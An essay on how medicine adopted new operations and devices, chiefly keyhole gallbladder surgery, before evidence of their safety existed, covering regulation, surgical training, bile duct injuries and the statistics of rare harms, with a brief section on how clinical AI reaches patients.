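# How Medicine Adopts New Technology Before the Safety Evidence, and What Clinical AI Can Learn

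## How new operations, devices and software reach patients

New drugs, devices, operations and software reach patients by different routes. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first test it on patients and submit the results to a regulator. A surgeon who wants to perform a new operation usually needs only the hospital's permission. The requirements for devices fall somewhere between these two, and machine-learning software now reaches patients by several routes.

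The differences matter because surgeons and hospitals have repeatedly made a new operation or device standard care before anyone had measured its harms. The best-known case is laparoscopic (keyhole) cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder through small cuts, usually to treat gallstones. The surgeon uses long instruments and a camera that shows the operation on a screen. Surgeons first described it in an academic journal in 1989. *Technological Change in “Ordinary Medicine”* (Tang, 2020), a history of the operation, reports that by 1993 it accounted for at least 80% of gallbladder removals in Canada and the United States. Tang links its uncontrolled spread to more complications, some of them fatal.

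People had worried about this well before 1989. In the 1970s, a US Senate committee asked whether costly new procedures should need "a reasonable amount of justification" before general use. The Office of Technology Assessment published *Assessing the Efficacy and Safety of Medical Technologies* in response in 1978.

### Why a drug needs trials and an operation does not

Drug testing follows a fixed order. Researchers first give the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to study safety and dose. They then look for signs of benefit in a larger group, and finally compare the drug with the standard treatment or a placebo in a full-scale trial. This last step is usually a randomized controlled trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the treatment. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must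 approve a drug before it is sold, and since 1962 the law has required evidence from controlled studies that the drug works.

No American agency has to approve a new operation before surgeons perform it. The FDA's powers cover products, and the law leaves surgical practice to the profession and to the states that license doctors. If a surgeon sets up a new operation as formal research, an ethics committee has to review the plan. If the surgeon regards it as a variation on ordinary treatment, usually nobody outside the hospital reviews it. Britain in the 1990s was much the same. Mowatt, Bower and colleagues (1997), in *When and how to assess fast-changing technologies*, a review for the National Health Service, found that the decision fell mostly to individual clinicians and local ethics committees, who had only fragmentary and often vague guidelines.

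The cardiologist David Spodick reviewed about 70 reports on treatments for heart and vascular disease published in specialty journals in 1971. Nine of the 16 qualifying studies of medical treatments had a control group, but none of the 49 studies of operations did. The sociologist McKinlay (1981) used these figures in *From “Promising Report” to “Standard Procedure”* to contrast the two kinds of treatment. Surgical research has improved since, though *Continuity of outcome assessment throughout the lifecycle of surgical research* still describes early studies of new operations as rare, and often small and uncontrolled.

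Mowatt and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether operations should go through the same process as drugs. John Bunker and colleagues drew attention to the gap between the two in 1978, but Love had already argued in 1975 that the comparison was a poor one. A drug has a fixed chemical composition, while an operation depends on manual skill and its details change as surgeons gain experience. Drug regulation is also expensive. An estimate from the early 1990s put the cost of bringing one drug into use at $300 million, and companies neglected so many possible treatments that Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983 to encourage their development. These are good reasons not to copy the whole drug system, but much weaker reasons to do no testing at all, since a treatment that depends on the surgeon's hands exposes the first patients to a risk that drug patients do not run.

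### Devices: premarket approval and 510(k) clearance

Congress gave the FDA broad authority over medical devices in 1976. The agency sorts devices by risk, and those in the highest-risk class, which includes replacement heart valves, normally need premarket approval. To get it, the manufacturer must present scientific evidence, usually including clinical data, that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

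Most moderate-risk devices take a shorter route called 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before marketing the device and must show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. The new device must also have either the same technological characteristics as the predicate or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they differ, the manufacturer must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough, and most submissions contain no clinical trial.

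A predicate may itself have reached the market through 510(k), based on an even older predicate. A series of small, individually reasonable changes can therefore connect a current device to one from before 1976 that nobody ever tested in a trial. Surgeons are also free to use a cleared instrument in new ways. Gynecologists had operated through laparoscopes for years when general surgeons began using them to remove gallbladders, and no law required a trial of the new operation.

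The lower barrier for devices also affects research budgets. Drug companies pay for trials because they cannot sell their drugs without them. *Randomized controlled trials*, a review of the evidence in vascular surgery, cites the view of the IDEAL group, an international collaboration on surgical research, that surgery lacks commercial research money partly because device makers do not face the same requirement. *Specific barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials on medical devices* reports that manufacturers also have a practical objection to trials, which take two to three years at best. By then, a newer model may have made the tested one obsolete.

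### Who lets a surgeon operate

That leaves the hospital as the main check on a new operation. In credentialing, the hospital verifies a clinician's qualifications, such as license, training and work history. In privileging, it permits the clinician to perform a particular procedure. In American hospitals, a committee of the medical staff normally reviews the application and the governing board grants the privileges. The surgeon's own colleagues therefore do much of the judging, and the hospital may have its own reasons for wanting the new operation. McKinlay mentions pressure from medical staff and the wish to look better than a nearby hospital.

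Privileges have to be specific, because skill in one operation carries over poorly to another. A surgeon who can remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery still needs separate training before operating on the colon that way, according to Gibbs and Auerbach in *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, a review for the US government's agency for healthcare quality. Each operation has its own learning curve, which is the fall in the complication rate as a surgeon, team or hospital gains experience with it. *Assessment of learning curves in complex surgical interventions* divides the curve into a starting level, a rate of improvement and a plateau. Training can improve the first two. If complications are still too frequent at the plateau, the cause is probably the operation or its instruments.

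Proctoring is the supervision of a clinician's first cases by someone already experienced in the procedure. Gibbs and Auerbach found one study, from Japan, that compared two amounts of supervision for keyhole gallbladder removal. Eight surgeons did ten supervised operations during their training, and eight others had only two observed sessions. Over the next 21 months, the first group had major complications in 0.5% of cases and the second in 2%. The difference is large, but the study was not randomized and had only 16 surgeons, who reported their own results by questionnaire. Experienced supervisors were also in short supply. Gibbs and Auerbach thought the surgical societies' training guidelines rested more on common sense and clinical experience than on rigorous evidence, and nobody knew how much hospitals considered them when granting privileges.

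Even a strict committee can establish only that a surgeon performs the operation competently. Finding out whether patients do better with the new operation than with the old one requires comparing the two.

### What a registry records that a trial does not

A trial follows selected patients for a limited time, often in specialist centers with committed investigators. A registry is an ongoing database that records every case of a procedure or device, with its outcomes. It includes frail patients whom a trial would exclude, a surgeon's first case as well as the hundredth, and implants that fail after ten years.

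It can also pick up harms too rare for a trial. Suppose that a serious injury happens to 2 patients in 1,000 with an old operation and to 5 in 1,000 with a new one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, a standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each arm of a trial:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ (0.005 − 0.002)² ≈ 6,100

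Detecting that a new operation more than doubles the rate of a rare injury can take a trial of over 12,000 patients, far more than most surgical trials enroll. A trial of a few hundred people can show that the operation reduces pain and shortens hospital stays, but it has almost no chance of detecting the increase in injuries.

Registries can mislead because doctors choose who gets which treatment. If they give the new operation to healthier patients, it will look safer than it is, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that somebody recorded. Most new treatments offer a moderate benefit at best, and Mowatt and colleagues warn that this bias can be as large as that benefit. *Specific barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials on medical devices* recommends starting a detailed registry alongside the randomised trial.

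### Equipoise and Buxton's law

Randomization must be ethical as well as practical. Most ethicists hold that doctors may leave a patient's treatment to chance only while there is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Mowatt and colleagues, drawing on work by Lilford and Jackson, distinguish an individual clinician's uncertainty from the profession's. If half of surgeons are convinced a new operation is better and half distrust it, the profession is in equipoise but hardly any individual surgeon is, so recruiting for a trial will be difficult even though the question is unresolved.

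The first people to take up a new technique tend to be those who believe in it, so equipoise is hard to maintain from the start. In 1987 the British health economist Martin Buxton described the difficulty of timing an evaluation, in a remark now known as Buxton's law: "it's always too early [to evaluate] until suddenly, unfortunately, it's too late" (quoted in Blencowe and Blazeby, 2016, *Beyond Buxton*). Early on, the technique is still changing and surgeons are still learning it, so a trial would test a version that will be out of use in a few years. Later, surgeons have made up their minds and patients are asking for the operation.

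According to *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning*, a trial has to begin after the technique has settled but before mass adoption. If mass adoption comes first, there is no good time for a trial.

Thomas Chalmers, an American physician, rejected the lower limit and argued in 1975 for randomizing from the first patient. He reasoned that patients in an uncontrolled early series give up a standard treatment for an unproven one, whereas randomized patients have an even chance of getting whichever is better. He also thought small pilot studies discouraged controlled trials, whatever the results. If the results look good, the doctor feels unable to withhold the treatment from a control group. If they look bad, the doctor drops the treatment, though the choice of patients may be to blame. If they look no different from those of the standard treatment, the doctor has little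 incentive to continue.

The usual argument against early trials, which Mowatt and colleagues trace to Bunker and Annetine Gelijns among others, is that surgeons are still inexperienced in the first cases, so a trial at that stage could discredit a good operation. Inexperience would affect the results. But delaying the trial doesn't spare patients from it, because the same beginners still perform the same operations, without a control group.

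Others have looked for a compromise. Barbara Stocking proposed running a quick, imprecise study when leading clinicians are interested in a technique but not yet committed to it, to see whether a full trial is worth the money. Mowatt and colleagues tried to identify that moment by counting publications year by year for six technologies, including keyhole gallbladder removal, but found no turning point that could serve as a signal. The IDEAL group has since proposed five stages, which *Tailoring study design to each stage of surgical innovation* lists as idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. Under this scheme, surgeons report every early case openly, pool their results as the technique stabilizes, and preferably run a randomized trial at the assessment stage. Blencowe and Blazeby support the scheme but point out that surgeons had no established method for deciding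 when a technique was stable enough to test.

### McKinlay's career of an innovation

McKinlay described the wider pattern in 1981 as a sequence of seven stages. First, a journal or newspaper enthusiastically reports that a few patients did well. Professional bodies and hospitals then adopt the innovation. In the third stage, the public comes to expect it and governments and insurers agree to pay for it, which McKinlay considered the point of no return. By the fourth stage it is standard procedure, supported by many uncontrolled studies, but nobody runs a randomized trial until the fifth. If the result is bad, the profession attacks the trial, using standards that nobody applied to the earlier studies. In the last stage support declines, usually because something newer is available.

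McKinlay's main example was coronary bypass surgery. In 1970 journals carried 77 papers on coronary artery surgery, covering more than 5,000 patients. Two of the studies had controls, and the results of both were unfavourable to the surgery. By 1981 more than 100,000 patients a year were having a bypass, at a cost of around $2 billion in the United States. By then, a trial of almost 600 patients with stable chest pain had found that the operation relieved the pain but made no difference to survival over the next two to three years. McKinlay harshly criticised doctors for thinking it acceptable to give every patient an unevaluated treatment but unethical to withhold it from some of them to find out whether it worked. He wanted governments to refuse to pay for the general use of anything that had not been shown to be effective.

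McKinlay called the stages a heuristic and did not expect every innovation to pass through all of them in order. He did expect the overwhelming majority to be discarded or discredited, but bypass surgery and the CT scanner, both of which he criticized, are in daily use, and later trials identified groups of patients who live longer after a bypass. He was more accurate about timing. Good evidence tended to arrive after the decisions it should have informed, whether or not the innovation proved worthwhile.

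### The routes for clinical AI

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning, including language models, to inform or carry out patient care. It reaches patients by several routes. Companies generally submit programs that read scans to the FDA as devices, mostly through 510(k). If a program has no predicate, the company can apply through De Novo, a separate route for novel devices of low or moderate risk, and the program can then serve as a predicate for later ones. Other products never go through device review. A 2016 law took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device, provided, among other conditions, that clinicians can check the basis for a recommendation. Some hospitals build their own prediction models or switch on the ones that come with their electronic records system. Companies sell note-writing tools as administrative aids, and doctors put clinical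 questions to general-purpose chatbots that no regulator has reviewed as devices. Mowatt and colleagues noticed something similar with videoconferencing in the 1990s, which other industries had developed and whose early stages were little known to the bodies that came to evaluate its medical uses.

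## 1987 to 1992: how keyhole gallbladder surgery spread

### The open operation and the keyhole one

By the 1980s surgeons had been removing gallbladders for a century and were good at it. They made a cut three to six inches long and could see and handle the organ directly. Tang cites 1987 figures of 0.4% for deaths and 7% for complications. The drawback was the slow recovery. Patients spent up to a week in the hospital and took as long as seven weeks to get back to normal. Gallstone attacks are painful but rarely an emergency, so people could put off the operation, some for years.

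*The phenomenal growth of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Chung and Broughan, 1992) describes how the keyhole version works. The surgeon inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide to make room, passes the laparoscope and its camera through a tube at the navel, and tilts the table so the bowel slides out of the way. Two graspers, inserted below the ribs, hold the gallbladder taut. Through a fourth puncture, the surgeon uses scissors, a hook or a laser to find the gallbladder's artery and the cystic duct, which joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct. The surgeon clips and cuts the artery and cystic duct, frees the gallbladder from the liver and pulls it out, collapsed, through one of the punctures.

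The operation inside the abdomen is the same as in open surgery, but the surgeon sees and feels much less of it. The flat screen gives no two-eyed sense of depth, and the long instruments pass on little of what fingers would feel. *Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Performed by Residents* also lists the instruments' limited range of movement and the loss of natural hand-eye coordination. Chung and Broughan thought surgeons adapted quickly to the flat view, but they still wanted patients to know that the operation took about twice as long, depended more on who performed it, and could go wrong in more ways. In one series of 100 patients, the average time fell from 130 minutes at the start to 75 after 50 cases, while most straightforward open operations took 45.

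### From a private clinic in Lyon to a trade hall in Kentucky

In 1968 Philippe Mouret, a surgeon in Lyon, began using a laparoscope to look inside patients for appendicitis before cutting them open. His hospital colleagues disapproved because they considered the laparoscope a gynecologist's tool, so he left for private practice. There he worked alongside a gynecologist and had the equipment at hand, according to Litynski (1999), in *Mouret, Dubois, and Perissat*. In March 1987 a patient asked him to treat her gallstones and some painful internal scar tissue in one session. He treated the scar tissue through the laparoscope, moved on to the gallbladder, and found at each step that he could put off making the large cut, until he had removed the gallbladder without it. The next morning she was angry with him because she had no big scar and didn't believe he had taken the gallbladder out.

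Mouret never published the case. He had operated for two and a half hours with one eye to the lens, lying across the patient's thigh. He had already performed about 8,000 laparoscopies, and he doubted that anyone could teach the technique. Jacques Périssat, a professor of surgery in Bordeaux, told Tang that reviewers had also rejected Mouret's manuscripts. When Mouret showed a film of his work in Paris in April 1988, people in the audience shouted that it was disgraceful. Their objection was reasonable, because the open operation already cured gallstones at little risk, so any injury that surgeons caused while learning the new one was avoidable.

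Video cameras for the laparoscope arrived later in 1987 and removed one obstacle by putting the picture on a screen, so the assistants could see what the surgeon saw and coordinate with him. Périssat had given up on laparoscopy years earlier, after colleagues teased him about a technique for "one-armed surgeons helped by blind assistants".

François Dubois, a professor in Paris, heard about Mouret from a nurse who had worked with him. He watched Mouret's videos in a hotel room, practiced on pigs and dogs, and began operating on patients in the spring of 1988. A French journal rejected his first report on the grounds that the technique was too dangerous. By Dubois's account, the editors changed their minds only after Americans became interested. The paper appeared in May 1989 and covered 63 cases.

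Two pairs of American surgeons had also started in 1988. Barry McKernan and William Saye, in Marietta, Georgia, expected their hospital to refuse, so they spent $20,000 of their own money on instruments and operated at an independent surgical center that June. Eddie Reddick and Douglas Olsen followed in September at their own hospital in Nashville. The hospital had already given them privileges for laparoscopy and for gallbladder removal, and Olsen told Tang that "we just put them together". Privileging was supposed to provide a check, but it did not count the combination as a new operation, so they did not need anyone's approval.

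Few surgeons took up the operation because of a journal article. In April 1989, two months after France's national academy of surgery dismissed his work, Périssat offered a film of the operation to the Society of American Gastrointestinal Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), which was meeting in Louisville, Kentucky. The organizers turned it down for the scientific program, apparently thinking it showed an ordinary open operation, and gave him a booth in the trade hall instead. This worked in his favor, because the film ran throughout the meeting instead of once to a small audience. Surgeons crowded around the booth and talked of starting to perform the operation the next day. SAGES grew from about 300 members at the time to about 2,000 within a year of the operation's American debut.

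That October, Reddick and Olsen showed their own films from the stands of instrument and laser companies at the American College of Surgeons' annual congress in Atlanta. Olsen remembers a crowd so thick that nobody else could get in. Nathaniel Soper, then an assistant professor in St. Louis, remembered most viewers walking off shaking their heads while a few rushed to buy instruments and sign up for courses. Olsen said that for every surgical clip that closed properly, four or five shot across the abdomen, and that he and Reddick cut those from the films.

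The operation then spread very quickly. Chung and Broughan conservatively estimated that 2% to 5% of American gallbladder removals in 1990 were laparoscopic. By the time they published in early 1992, the share was 80% at many institutions, and a year later it was at least 80% across the United States and Canada. In March 1991, a panel convened by the American Medical Association judged the operation appropriate on grounds of both safety and effectiveness. *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1991), which reports the verdict, also records that no trial had yet compared the operation with open surgery, and that there was "virtually no literature on complication rates".

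### Patient demand and where it came from

Surgeons at the time mostly said that patients had driven the change, and Chung and Broughan put demand first among the causes. People who had been living with their gallstones were now willing to have surgery. In the southeastern Pennsylvania data that Tang cites, gallbladder removals rose by about 57% between 1988 and 1992, while appendix and hernia operations stayed level. A mother of two in New Jersey had resisted the open operation for eight years because she couldn't spare six weeks. She had the keyhole operation between work on a Monday and a parent-teacher conference that Thursday. Surgeons liked to tell stories about women who wanted to wear bikinis, but the patients who spoke to newspapers talked mainly about pain and time off work.

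The benefit to patients was large, though nobody had measured it well. In the series of 100 patients, they returned to full activity after an average of 12.8 days. Chung and Broughan distrusted such figures because the date of return depends a good deal on a patient's job, motivation and expectations.

Tang's main contribution is to ask how patients had heard of the operation. Many had read about it in a newspaper, often in a story or advertisement that a hospital or surgeon had helped produce. For most of its history the American Medical Association had treated advertising by doctors as unethical. In 1975 the Federal Trade Commission charged that the ban broke antitrust law, and the association eventually had to give it up. Hospitals learned to advertise same-day hernia repair during the 1980s, so they knew how to promote keyhole gallbladder removal when it arrived. The earliest newspaper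 item Tang found on the operation is a June 1989 advertisement for a public talk by Reddick. A Mississippi hospital told readers that with its laser surgery they could "SAVE your days off for Vacation". When a Milwaukee surgeon did the first case in Wisconsin, at least eight papers around the state reported it. Much of the early publicity focused on the laser, which surgeons soon replaced with ordinary electrical cutting instruments.

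This publicity drew patients to the first surgeons who offered the operation, and soon drew them away from surgeons who did not. John Bagnato performed Mississippi's first keyhole gallbladder removal in Hattiesburg in December 1989. Three weeks later he had patients from all over the state, some waiting in motels for their turn. The first surgeon in town to offer it, the *Wall Street Journal* explained, "gets all the gallbladders for a while". A surgeon in Ozark, Alabama, spent months on waiting lists for a course and for instruments, and by the time he did his first case he had already lost patients to a hospital in the next town. When one hospital in Wichita, Kansas, began offering the operation in February 1990, the city's three other major hospitals followed within three months. Gallbladder removal was a large part of general surgery, so a surgeon who did not offer the keyhole version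 could expect to lose many patients.

In 1991, surgeons did about 75% of gallbladder removals in southeastern Pennsylvania by keyhole, compared with 30% in both Ontario and Scotland, where public systems pay for care. This fits Tang's argument that competition sped up adoption, although public hospitals may also have been slower to buy the equipment. But Canada as a whole had caught up by 1993, so advertising and competition probably brought the change forward by a year or two, and surgeons would have made it without them. A year or two still mattered because surgeons could have used the time to train properly.

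### The courses and who paid for them

Reddick and Olsen ran their first formal course in Nashville in November 1989. Surgeons paid $3,000 for two days of lectures and practice on pigs, or $1,000 to spend a day watching Reddick operate. By February 1990 Reddick claimed to have trained more than 500 surgeons.

Instrument companies soon put money into the training. U.S. Surgical, a Connecticut manufacturer, helped Saye and Reddick set up a training center in Marietta with nine operating rooms and $2 million of equipment. According to Saye, the company offered to support 90 courses in 18 months. It paid the tuition for any empty places, and its sales force recruited doctors to fill them. In return, the center used some of the company's products exclusively. More than 1,300 doctors attended between June and December 1990. Olsen later compared the arrangement to a puppy mill. The company earned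 money when surgeons began operating and needed instruments, and it had much less reason to care whether they were ready.

Training varied from course to course. Surgeons practiced by picking seeds out of cantaloupes and skinning pieces of chicken inside a cardboard box. In the better courses they also removed gallbladders from pigs, but some courses included no animal work. The academic surgeons who complained about commercial courses did not offer much more time themselves. Their model course, which George Berci of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles developed with colleagues in the fall of 1989, lasted three days. Trainees worked on pigs in teams of three, and each operated once, assisted once and held the camera once.

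SAGES had hoped that its board members would learn from the pioneers and teach the directors of training programs, who would then teach surgeons in community hospitals. But the academic courses filled up at once, and surgeons who had only just learned the operation began teaching it. Bagnato was planning classes within weeks of his first case, and by the summer of 1990 he had reportedly trained 100 surgeons.

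Nobody was in a position to stop surgeons from taking up the keyhole operation. Tang contrasts this with the surgeons who developed metal plates and screws for broken bones in the 1960s. They controlled the supply of the special instruments and gave early access only to surgeons who had completed their training and met their standard. Keyhole instruments were adapted from gynecologists' equipment and sold by several competing manufacturers. A surgeon might have to wait for delivery but could order them without proving any competence.

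### Why experienced surgeons thought a short course was enough

Many surgeons kept preparing after the course. The Milwaukee surgeon spent extra time in an animal laboratory, and others assisted gynecologists or asked them to help with their first cases. But a good number did no further preparation. José Escarce, Judy Shea and Sanford Schwartz later studied how surgeons had trained, and Tang reports their figures for those who took up the operation in 1989 or the first quarter of 1990. Most of these surgeons had to learn to work in a new way, yet 35% did their first case without ever having assisted a more experienced colleague at one, and 58% did it without a more experienced surgeon assisting them. These were the earliest adopters, when there were few experienced colleagues to ask, so the figures may be worse than for surgeons who started later.

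Escarce and colleagues thought habit was part of the explanation. Most new operations are small variations on old ones, and a trained surgeon can usually learn them by watching. Keyhole gallbladder removal looked like one of these because the anatomy and the order of the steps were familiar. Olsen said that he and Reddick saw it as a different approach to an operation surgeons had been doing for a hundred years. Périssat described colleagues who watched an expert and concluded that, having done 3,000 open operations, they could do this one the next day. The edited films made this easier to believe, as did teachers who had learned fast themselves. Bagnato, who went from first interest to first case in three or four weeks, told a reporter that the average surgeon should be able to pick it up.

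Open surgeons knew the anatomy and how to remove a gallbladder, but they could have done thousands of open operations without learning any laparoscopy. This is why Périssat turned down the requests for training that followed his success in Louisville. Surgeons asked him where they could learn keyhole gallbladder removal, and he thought it was "the wrong question". They first had to learn to work through a laparoscope, starting with how to inflate the abdomen properly, and that would take a long time. He also conceded that the French professors who had dismissed his film were right to fear for patients while surgeons learned.

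Some of the course teachers agreed with him. Jan Armstrong, a researcher who observed courses in 1990 and 1991, heard one instructor tell surgeons who had booked their first case for the following week to cancel it. In December 1989, the surgeon Alfred Cuschieri had warned in the journal of Edinburgh's Royal College of Surgeons that, without adequate safeguards, the new operation "could turn out to be a surgical nightmare". He asked for something closer to Périssat's approach, with courses that taught the basic laparoscopic skills of exposing tissue, dissecting, controlling bleeding and tying knots, rather than gallbladder removal itself.

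## Bile duct injuries and the surgeon's learning curve

Surgeons who repair damaged bile ducts were among the first to see the harm from keyhole gallbladder removal. In 1991 the British surgeon Lord Smith of Marlow questioned some of them at a meeting of the American College of Surgeons, and the first four told him of more than 30 injuries. McMahon (1993) recounts this in *Clinical Studies Comparing Laparoscopic and Minilaparotomy Cholecystectomy* and adds that specialist units on both sides of the Atlantic were reporting a dramatic increase in referrals. These reports were a warning, but nobody could calculate an injury rate from them because the total number of operations behind them was unknown.

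A bile duct injury is damage to the main duct that carries bile from the liver to the gut. It can be a small tear, which the surgeon stitches at once, or a complete cut that nobody notices until bile has leaked into the abdomen. To repair a complete cut, a surgeon usually has to join a loop of bowel to what is left of the duct. The join can narrow later, and some patients have repeated infections, further operations and cirrhosis. Gigot, Etienne and colleagues (1997), in *The dramatic reality of biliary tract injury during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, surveyed Belgian surgeons about 65 injured patients. Nine percent of the patients died, and the duct narrowed again in a third of the survivors during a typical follow-up of four years.

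### How surgeons cut the wrong duct

Bile leaves the liver through the right and left hepatic ducts, which join to form the common hepatic duct. The cystic duct from the gallbladder then joins the common hepatic duct to form the common bile duct, which continues down behind the first part of the bowel. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon has to cut the cystic duct while leaving the common hepatic and common bile ducts intact. The cystic duct lies close to the other two, and fat and connective tissue cover all three.

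The typical injury happens when the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct. Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) reconstructed this error in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, using the records of 252 referred patients, which included operative notes, X-rays and unedited videotapes of 22 of the operations. In 61% of the cases, the surgeon had cut through the common bile duct and removed a piece of it along with the gallbladder.

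In these patients, tissue held the neck of the gallbladder against the common bile duct and hid the cystic duct. When the surgeon pulled on the gallbladder to start the dissection, the common duct stood out and seemed to run straight into the gallbladder. Pulling toward the patient's head instead of to the side made this worse, because it brought the two ducts into line. As the surgeon cleared the tissue around the common duct, it looked more and more like the cystic duct because it now moved with the gallbladder, and the surgeon clipped and cut it.

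After the first cut, the surgeon was working on the wrong side of the main bile duct. On reaching the upper part of the duct, the surgeon mistook it for scar tissue or an extra duct and cut it too. In 27% of these cases, the surgeon also injured the artery to the right side of the liver, often after mistaking it for the gallbladder's artery.

In most of the remaining injuries, the surgeon worked too close to an unseen duct and damaged its side with clips or heat. Others involved the right hepatic duct, which in some people runs low enough to be mistaken for the cystic duct.

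### Errors of perception

Way and colleagues attributed 97% of 252 bile duct injuries to misperception and 3% to faulty technique. The videotapes showed surgeons working neatly, with little blood loss. In three quarters of the cases, the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting an injury, and in 22% the written report recorded nothing unusual.

Surgeons often held to their first impression despite good evidence against it. In 60 of the operations, they took a routine cholangiogram, an X-ray of the bile ducts after an injection of dye. The injury was visible on 43 of these X-rays, but the surgeons read only nine of the 43 correctly. When surgeons ordered the X-ray because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases. Way and colleagues attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against a judgment already made.

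Surgeons had also cut out pieces of the common duct in open operations, but much less often. The laparoscope's flat picture and fixed viewpoint probably both contributed to the increase. Way and colleagues thought the loss of touch mattered most, since in an open operation a surgeon can feel the shape of the gallbladder through the tissue covering it.

The figure of 97% depends partly on how Way and colleagues sorted the cases. They counted an error as misperception if the surgeon deliberately cut a duct they had misidentified, or damaged an unseen duct they believed was a safe distance away. They counted it as a fault of skill only if the surgeon worked clumsily or accidentally cut a correctly identified duct. A surgeon who cut too soon, before exposing enough of the anatomy, would fall into the first group, though many teachers would call that poor technique. Way and colleagues observed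 that the dissections were clean but, in retrospect, incomplete. They also had no uninjured patients for comparison, so they could not tell how often other surgeons had faced the same misleading view and recognized it.

Still, the sequence on the tapes explains why a surgeon skilled in open surgery could make this mistake in a case that seemed routine. It also suggests that telling surgeons to be more careful would achieve little. Way and colleagues noted that extra training in other high-risk occupations had produced disappointing and short-lived improvements in errors of this kind. They preferred to change the procedure or the equipment, and argued that the usual bile duct injury did not meet the definition of negligence.

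### The critical view of safety

In 1995 the surgeon Steven Strasberg, with Nathaniel Soper and another colleague, introduced the term "critical view of safety" for three conditions that a surgeon should meet before cutting any duct or artery. The surgeon first clears the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the liver. The surgeon then frees the lowest part of the gallbladder from the liver, so that the liver shows through the gap. Finally, the surgeon checks that exactly two structures run into the gallbladder, which should be the cystic duct and the gallbladder's artery.

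Surgeons had commonly identified the cystic duct by following a duct that seemed to lead into the gallbladder. With this method, a surgeon can mistake a common bile duct stuck to the gallbladder for the cystic duct. The stricter test should prevent this mistake, because clearing the triangle exposes the real cystic duct. If inflammation prevents this view, the surgeon has a reason to stop and take an X-ray, call a colleague or convert to open surgery.

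The reasoning behind the critical view is good, but the evidence that it prevents injuries is weak. Pucher, Brunt and colleagues (2018), in *Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, found several large series in which surgeons used it routinely and reported no injuries. They also found that accounts of injuries rarely mention that the surgeon had used it. Both findings are encouraging, though surgeons who follow the method faithfully may also be more careful in other ways. A trial would settle the question, but they calculated that it would need 16,989 patients in each arm to detect a halving of a 0.3% injury rate, and they thought it highly unlikely that anyone would run one.

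Eight years after Strasberg's paper, Way and colleagues wrote that none of the proposed changes to the steps of the keyhole operation seemed likely to make it safer. They wanted surgeons to take more X-rays. In the Belgian survey, surgeons discovered 68% of injuries during the operation when they took an X-ray and 32% when they did not. Early discovery allows an early repair, but in many of these cases the surgeon had already cut the duct.

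### Why small series looked safe

Pucher and colleagues give 0.1% to 0.2% as the accepted rate of bile duct injury in open surgery. McMahon's review supports this, with 115 injuries among 57,383 patients in 13 series of open operations, or 0.2%. Most of the injuries came from a study of hospital discharge records in California and Maryland, whose authors thought they had overcounted. Without that study the rate is 0.16%.

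The first reports of keyhole gallbladder removal did not show a much higher rate of bile duct injury than open surgery. In 21 single-center reports that McMahon collected, each with at least 300 patients, the combined rate was 0.26%, and ten of the centers reported no injuries. In 16 larger audits that pooled cases from many hospitals, the combined rate was 0.47%. McMahon suggests that the single-center rate was lower because surgeons with bad results are less likely to publish them, and because the surgeons who did publish had already done hundreds of cases, whereas most of those in the audits were still learning.

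A clean record should also be distrusted because it may be due to chance. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of a simple rule for interpreting such a record. Hans Troidl, one of the paper's authors, had reported four bile duct injuries in his own first 400 cases, one of them fatal.

If the true injury rate is p, the chance of doing n operations without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

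(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the result is known as the rule of three. If a surgeon has done 63 operations without a bile duct injury, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 63, or about 4.8%. The surgeon's true rate could be more than 20 times that of open surgery, and no one could tell from the record.

A surgeon would need 600 operations in a row without an injury to rule out an injury rate above 0.5%, and 1,500 to rule out a rate above 0.2%. The largest of the ten injury-free series in McMahon's review had 1,022 patients.

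Randomized trials had the same problem, since distinguishing an injury rate of 0.2% from one of 0.5% takes about 6,100 patients in each arm. Even then, investigators would expect only about 12 injuries in one arm and 30 in the other. With 150 patients in each arm, a more typical size for a surgical trial, the keyhole group would have a 47% chance of showing no injuries even if the true rate were 0.5%. Pucher and colleagues found 18 randomized trials that reported complications of keyhole gallbladder removal. Together these trials had 4,549 patients, fewer than a single arm of the larger trial would need.

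A difference too small for these trials to detect still affected many people. American surgeons were removing about 600,000 gallbladders a year, and by 1993 they were doing 80% of these operations by keyhole surgery. At that volume, an increase in the injury rate from 0.2% to 0.5% means more than 1,400 additional injuries a year.

### How the risk fell with experience

The best-known evidence of a learning curve comes from *A prospective analysis of 1518 laparoscopic cholecystectomies* (Southern Surgeons Club, 1991). The Club collected data on patients as they had the operation, half of them in academic hospitals and half in private ones. Seven patients (0.5%) had a bile duct injury. The rate was 2.2% among the first 13 patients of each surgical group and 0.1% among later patients. The Club concluded that low rates of other complications probably made up for the slightly higher rate of duct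 injury.

The fall from 2.2% to 0.1% is large, but it is based on only seven injuries. The percentages imply six injuries among roughly 270 early patients and one among the 1,250 or so who followed. With only one later injury, the true later rate could be as high as 0.45%. Thirteen is also an unusual cutoff to choose in advance. If the surgeons chose it after seeing when the injuries occurred, the contrast between early and late cases is exaggerated.

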